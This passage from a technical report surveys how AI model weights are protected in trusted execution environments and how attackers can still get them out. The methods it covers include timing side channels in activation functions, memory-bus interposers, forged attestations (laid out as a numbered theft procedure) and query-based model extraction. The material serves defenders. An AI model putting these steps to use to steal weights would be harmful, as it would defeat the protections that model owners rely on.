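Kiri and colleagues instead keep both the model and the inference program in ordinary memory, where the secure world protects them. This creates a third environment, called Shangri-La, between the two existing worlds. The rest of the device's software can't read or alter its contents. The inference program can use sensors directly but can't access the secure world, so a bug in the program may leak the model but not the secure world's keys.

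The owner can also limit how many times a customer may run the model, which slows black-box theft. After each run, the device produces a signed proof that the approved program used the right model and took its input from the real sensor. A hospital could check a heart monitor's result this way without seeing the patient's raw data.

On a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, which implies that an inference took a little over a second. The secure world needed 95.64% less trusted code than in earlier designs. The overhead is low partly because the microcontroller runs the model on its single CPU core without handing work to an accelerator. Kiri and colleagues tested image classification with a camera, a much smaller task than generating text. They assume that the attacker doesn't open the chip, disturb its operation or measure its power use, all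 of which are easier when the attacker owns the device.

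## What attackers can still extract from hardware-protected models

When a CPU's TEE and a GPU's confidential mode both work as intended, whoever runs the host can't read the weights with software or by tapping the links between the chips. Asad and Grunseid describe the protection as continuous, from the confidential VM across PCIe and NVLink to the GPU's memory. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, can change traffic on the bus, and can replace the GPU's firmware or pull the GPU out of the server. A security processor on the GPU wipes the GPU's memory and deletes the session keys before that memory becomes visible on the bus again.

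The host can still shut the service down. The software inside the VM can read everything, so the protection also depends on that software. Reused masks and most published methods of disguising weights failed even though the TEE itself worked. A protected accelerator needs neither masks nor disguises, so a thief has to steal the weights another way.

### Tapping the links

Gu and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by snooping on unencrypted memory and PCIe buses. With confidential mode on, an attacker who taps a bus gets ciphertext but can still see how much data crosses and when. On the H100, some control information is also visible.

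Gu and colleagues examined the shared memory through which NVIDIA's driver sends commands to the GPU's main control processor. They could decode 1,588 types of command inside the VM, but the commands' contents were unreadable in the shared memory. Most of the bookkeeping around the commands was in plaintext there, so a host can see when commands are sent and whether they have finished. It can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

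The researchers also timed 4,394 data transfers through the same processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so timing roughly reveals a transfer's size. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data and either making transfer times constant or adding noise to them. They could not assess the closed CUDA driver's own copies and kernel launches, the path that matters most for a model.

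None of these leaks reveals any weights. The host can estimate the model's size by counting the pieces that pass through the bounce buffer, but the size of the encrypted file in storage already reveals that. If the loader copies one matrix at a time, the sizes might also reveal the matrices' shapes, and the intervals between output tokens show how long each step takes. These details could help someone guess a secret architecture, but they hardly matter for a fine-tuned Llama, whose architecture is public. The exposure of traffic between GPUs may also depend on switch settings that tenants of a shared Blackwell server can't attest.

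### Watching the enclave at work

An enclave hides the contents of its memory, but the operating system controls when it runs. An attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt an SGX enclave after every instruction and record which 4 KB page of memory it used. Intel leaves it to programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that common neural-network software doesn't meet this requirement. Many activation functions, such as sigmoid, use an exponential. In SGX's standard library, the exponential function returns early if its input is above about 88.72, because the result would be too large to store. The early return takes fewer instructions, so the attacker can tell whether the input was above that threshold.

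Suppose a neuron multiplies the attacker's input by a secret weight and passes the product to this function. The attacker varies the input until the code switches from one case to the other. If the switch happens at an input of 3.2164, the weight is 88.72168 ÷ 3.2164, or about 27.58. A neuron with 11 inputs has 11 weights and a bias, a constant added to the sum. The attacker finds at least 12 switching points, each of which gives one linear equation, and solves for all 12 numbers.

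The main target was a small network that predicts insurance costs, running in SGX with TensorFlow's software for microcontrollers. The attack recovered the 1,200 parameters of its first layer, slightly more than half of the total:

| Search steps per parameter | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8% | 450% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 55 | 0.04% | 15% |

Each step is one query, so 20 steps per parameter means 24,000 queries, plus some for calibration. The attack recovered nearly all the weights accurately, which Spielman and colleagues call a complete recovery, but a few estimates remained far from the true values, perhaps because very small weights are hard to solve for precisely. The attacker needed full control of the operating system, knowledge of the program and the architecture, and the freedom to choose inputs, but not physical access or the model's outputs.

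Deeper layers were much harder to recover. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't push large numbers through it to reach the switching points in the next layer. In a second network, which multiplies two numbers, the researchers recovered the first layer but got only partial information about the second. For one neuron, they found 35 switching points, more than the five needed to solve for its weights, but they couldn't solve for them because they didn't know the signs.

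Spielman and colleagues did not test Transformers, but a language model should be harder still to attack, because its users choose tokens rather than arbitrary numbers and its normalisation layers rescale the data. Even without these obstacles, at 20 queries per weight, extracting one gate matrix of Llama-3-8B would take more than a billion queries.

The result matters most for partitioned inference, which typically keeps the non-linear functions in the enclave. Li and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model for customers' devices, but a customer who controls the operating system could use this one. A confidential GPU runs the activation functions itself, so interrupting the CPU doesn't reveal their steps.

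### Writing code that doesn't leak

Spielman and colleagues also checked popular software for the same weakness. TensorFlow's standard version had no such leak in the four functions they tested, but PyTorch's sigmoid leaked. PyTorch's softmax was safe only if the processor reported support for certain vector instructions, and inside SGX the host can falsify that report. In the microcontroller software, ReLU leaked when they turned compiler optimisation off but was safe with the default settings. These differences were accidental, because the developers were aiming for speed.

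The most reliable fix is to write functions that take the same steps for every input, as cryptographic libraries do. Rounding or rescaling the inputs and limiting queries make the fast search harder. On recent Intel processors, AEX-Notify prevents an attacker from stepping through an enclave one instruction at a time, but the enclave's developer has to switch it on. It also doesn't hide which pages the enclave uses. Confidential VMs need similar care because researchers have single-stepped AMD SEV and Intel TDX as well.

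GPUs also have side channels. Gu and colleagues list attacks through shared caches, electromagnetic emissions and weak separation between users of one GPU. These typically assume that the attacker and the victim share direct access to the GPU, so confidential mode blocks many of them unless the attacker first breaks into the VM. Confidential mode doesn't prevent an attacker from measuring emissions, because a chip that computes on plaintext weights still gives off signals. Spielman and colleagues cite work that recovered full models from power use or electromagnetic emissions, but the attacker must be close to the chip.

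### A circuit board under the memory module

Server TEEs also leak information through their memory encryption. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer who can't decrypt it can still recognise repeated values. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing ciphertext. AMD's Zen 5 processors have since hidden a VM's encrypted memory from the host's software, but this doesn't stop someone who physically taps the memory.

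Three attacks published in 2025 do so with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The first two teams' interposers cost $50 to $1,000, according to *Security Highlight* (2025) by Keysight, a test equipment maker.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Reported cost | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
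| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | up to $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory. Intel acknowledges that this can let an attacker read and write SGX's protected data at will. The team behind Battering RAM had shown a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, notes that Battering RAM also defeats the firmware fixes that followed BadRAM. KU Leuven says that data-centre maintenance staff and government agencies might get the necessary access, and that the attack leaves no trace.

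Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) brought the passive method to current servers in *TEE.fail*. They built their interposer with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They compared encrypted values on the memory bus with a dictionary of known ones and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines. The attacker must also control the operating system kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but a dishonest host already does.

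The weakness comes from a trade-off similar to the one phone chips face. Early SGX stored extra data to detect changes and replays, and it could protect at most 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB, Intel switched to simpler encryption without those checks. A confidential VM holding a large model needs that capacity.

### What a forged attestation is worth

The most serious consequence for a model owner is that TEE.fail can recover the key behind Intel's attestation. A key server that releases weights to any machine with a valid Intel signature can then no longer tell a TEE from an ordinary computer:

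1. The thief extracts the attestation key from a server that they own and whose status Intel still lists as fully up to date.
2. The thief runs an ordinary program, on any machine, and gives it a fresh key pair.
3. The thief writes an attestation document that contains the approved software hashes and the new public key, and signs it with the stolen key.
4. The key server finds nothing wrong and sends the key that decrypts the weights.

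With the stolen key, the thief needs only the encrypted file, which the usual threat model assumes an attacker can copy. The thief then gets every weight exactly, without querying the model. The cloud provider's guards and cameras don't prevent this, because the thief tampers with their own server and the stolen key works elsewhere.

Requiring a GPU report as well doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation using a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own program ran without any TEE protection. They didn't have to break NVIDIA's signature. One target was dstack, software from Phala that Yin and Wang also used to launch their test VMs. A key server that accepts CPU and GPU reports needs proof that both chips are in the same machine.

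Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Intel regards physical attacks of this kind as outside what its memory encryption protects against, and it did not plan to assign the DDR4 attacks a CVE number. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5 servers with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for the same reason. Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 that helps against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption with a software update, and they expect these attacks to work for the foreseeable future.

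A model owner can limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting only particular processors. Intel notes that platform owners can identify the machines they control by their certificates. A key server could therefore release weights only to servers that a trusted cloud provider has listed, and a key stolen from any other machine would be useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or location checks.

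This requires some trust in the cloud provider, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary. A list of approved servers helps little if the model runs on a customer's premises, because the suspected thief then has physical possession of the approved server. For models that must be defended against state-sponsored theft, the RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite requires a TEE with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their server TEEs don't meet that requirement on their own.

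### Is memory inside the GPU package safe?

An interposer must be installed in a slot, and the H100's unencrypted memory has none because it is inside the GPU package. According to Gu and colleagues, opening the package to probe the connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

That argument is reasonable for now, but it relies on the cost and difficulty of the attack rather than on mathematics. Someone trying to steal a model worth tens of millions of dollars could afford to ruin several $30,000 GPUs. The estimated price of tapping server memory also fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 once hobbyist methods worked, although opening a chip package requires far more equipment than a soldering iron. Only measurements by people who have tried the attack could settle how safe the memory is.

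Newer GPUs might encrypt this memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the Blackwell-generation B100 does, but they had no access to one in confidential mode. Their claim conflicts with Yin and Wang's account of Blackwell, so an owner worried about physical attacks should ask NVIDIA directly.

The RTX Pro 6000 supports confidential mode but uses GDDR7 memory, which normally sits in separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU, so the argument from packaging wouldn't apply to it. GDDR7 would be harder to tap than a DDR5 module because it is much faster and soldered in place, but a thief wouldn't have to open the GPU's package. If that card's memory is also unencrypted, its protection against a customer with physical access is weaker than an H100's.

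### A program that is allowed to read everything

The software inside the confidential VM decrypts the weights, so one bug there can expose all of them. Depending on the bug, an attacker may only need to send a request, as any ordinary user can. For language models, this software includes an operating system, Python, PyTorch and a serving program such as vLLM, which add up to millions of lines of code. The VM also has full control over the GPU's configuration, so breaking into the VM defeats the GPU's protection too.

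Pattern Labs and Anthropic give several rules for this software:

- **Treat all input as hostile.** Faulty handling of a prompt or a model file could let an attacker run code in the enclave. The host can also pose as a server that the enclave contacts, for instance to look up a network address, and send a malicious reply.
- **Include as little as possible.** The guide recommends starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries that the program needs.
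- **Check the finished program as well as its source code.** An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can add a leak that no reader of the source would find. With a reproducible build, every party can compile the code and confirm that the result is identical.
- **Refuse keys to debug versions and old versions.** Debug mode lets the host look inside the enclave. An old version may contain a known flaw, and its attestation remains genuine, so the key server has to reject it explicitly.

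The last two rules matter for the performance fixes described earlier. Adding a worker thread to vLLM or SGLang changes the program's hash, so the parties must audit the new version, and the key server must approve it and stop accepting the old one. The same applies to firmware. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes a flaw Google found in AMD's microcode checks that let an attacker load malicious processor code despite SEV-SNP.

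The location of the key server also matters. The guide compares three options:

| Key server | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account, or the provider itself, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine that the owner runs | The owner must secure it, connect it over an outside network and check attestation documents correctly |
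| Inside the enclave | Difficult to build, because some enclaves have no lasting storage |

The first option is the easiest, but a cloud provider that can edit the rules doesn't need to break the TEE. RAND's two highest security levels require keys that never leave the enclave, which in effect requires the third option. For especially dangerous models, the guide also suggests keeping the key server offline except when a new enclave has to load the weights.

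### Copying the model through its answers

An attacker who can only query the model can still imitate it. Florian Tramèr and four colleagues showed in 2016 that answers that include probabilities can be enough to duplicate small models. According to Spielman and colleagues, this takes about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, duplicating Llama-3-8B would take 800 billion queries, so an attacker would instead train a smaller or similar model on far fewer answers. That model would copy useful behaviour but not the weights, and might fail where the original would not.

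Other attacks try to recover the parameters themselves. Spielman and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that treats the task like code-breaking. It recovered the sign information for each neuron in an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters in about half an hour on one GPU. They also suggest that an attacker could recover the first layer through a side channel, fix those weights in a copy, and train the remaining layers on the model's outputs. They have not tested this, but a partial leak could make the model easier to imitate.

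An owner can return less detail, limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns. A hosted service can do this for each account. On a customer's device, the enclave itself has to count queries and prevent the customer from resetting the count. Kiri and colleagues' design for microcontrollers does this.

Monitoring prompts for signs of model extraction conflicts with protecting users' privacy. If prompts stay encrypted until they reach the enclave, the owner can't inspect them from outside it. The enclave could run the check itself, but users would have to accept a program that inspects their prompts and reports on them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that users be able to verify that the enclave uses their data only for inference. Without such a check, the owner can still count queries but can't distinguish a customer who uses the model heavily from an attacker who extracts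 it slowly.
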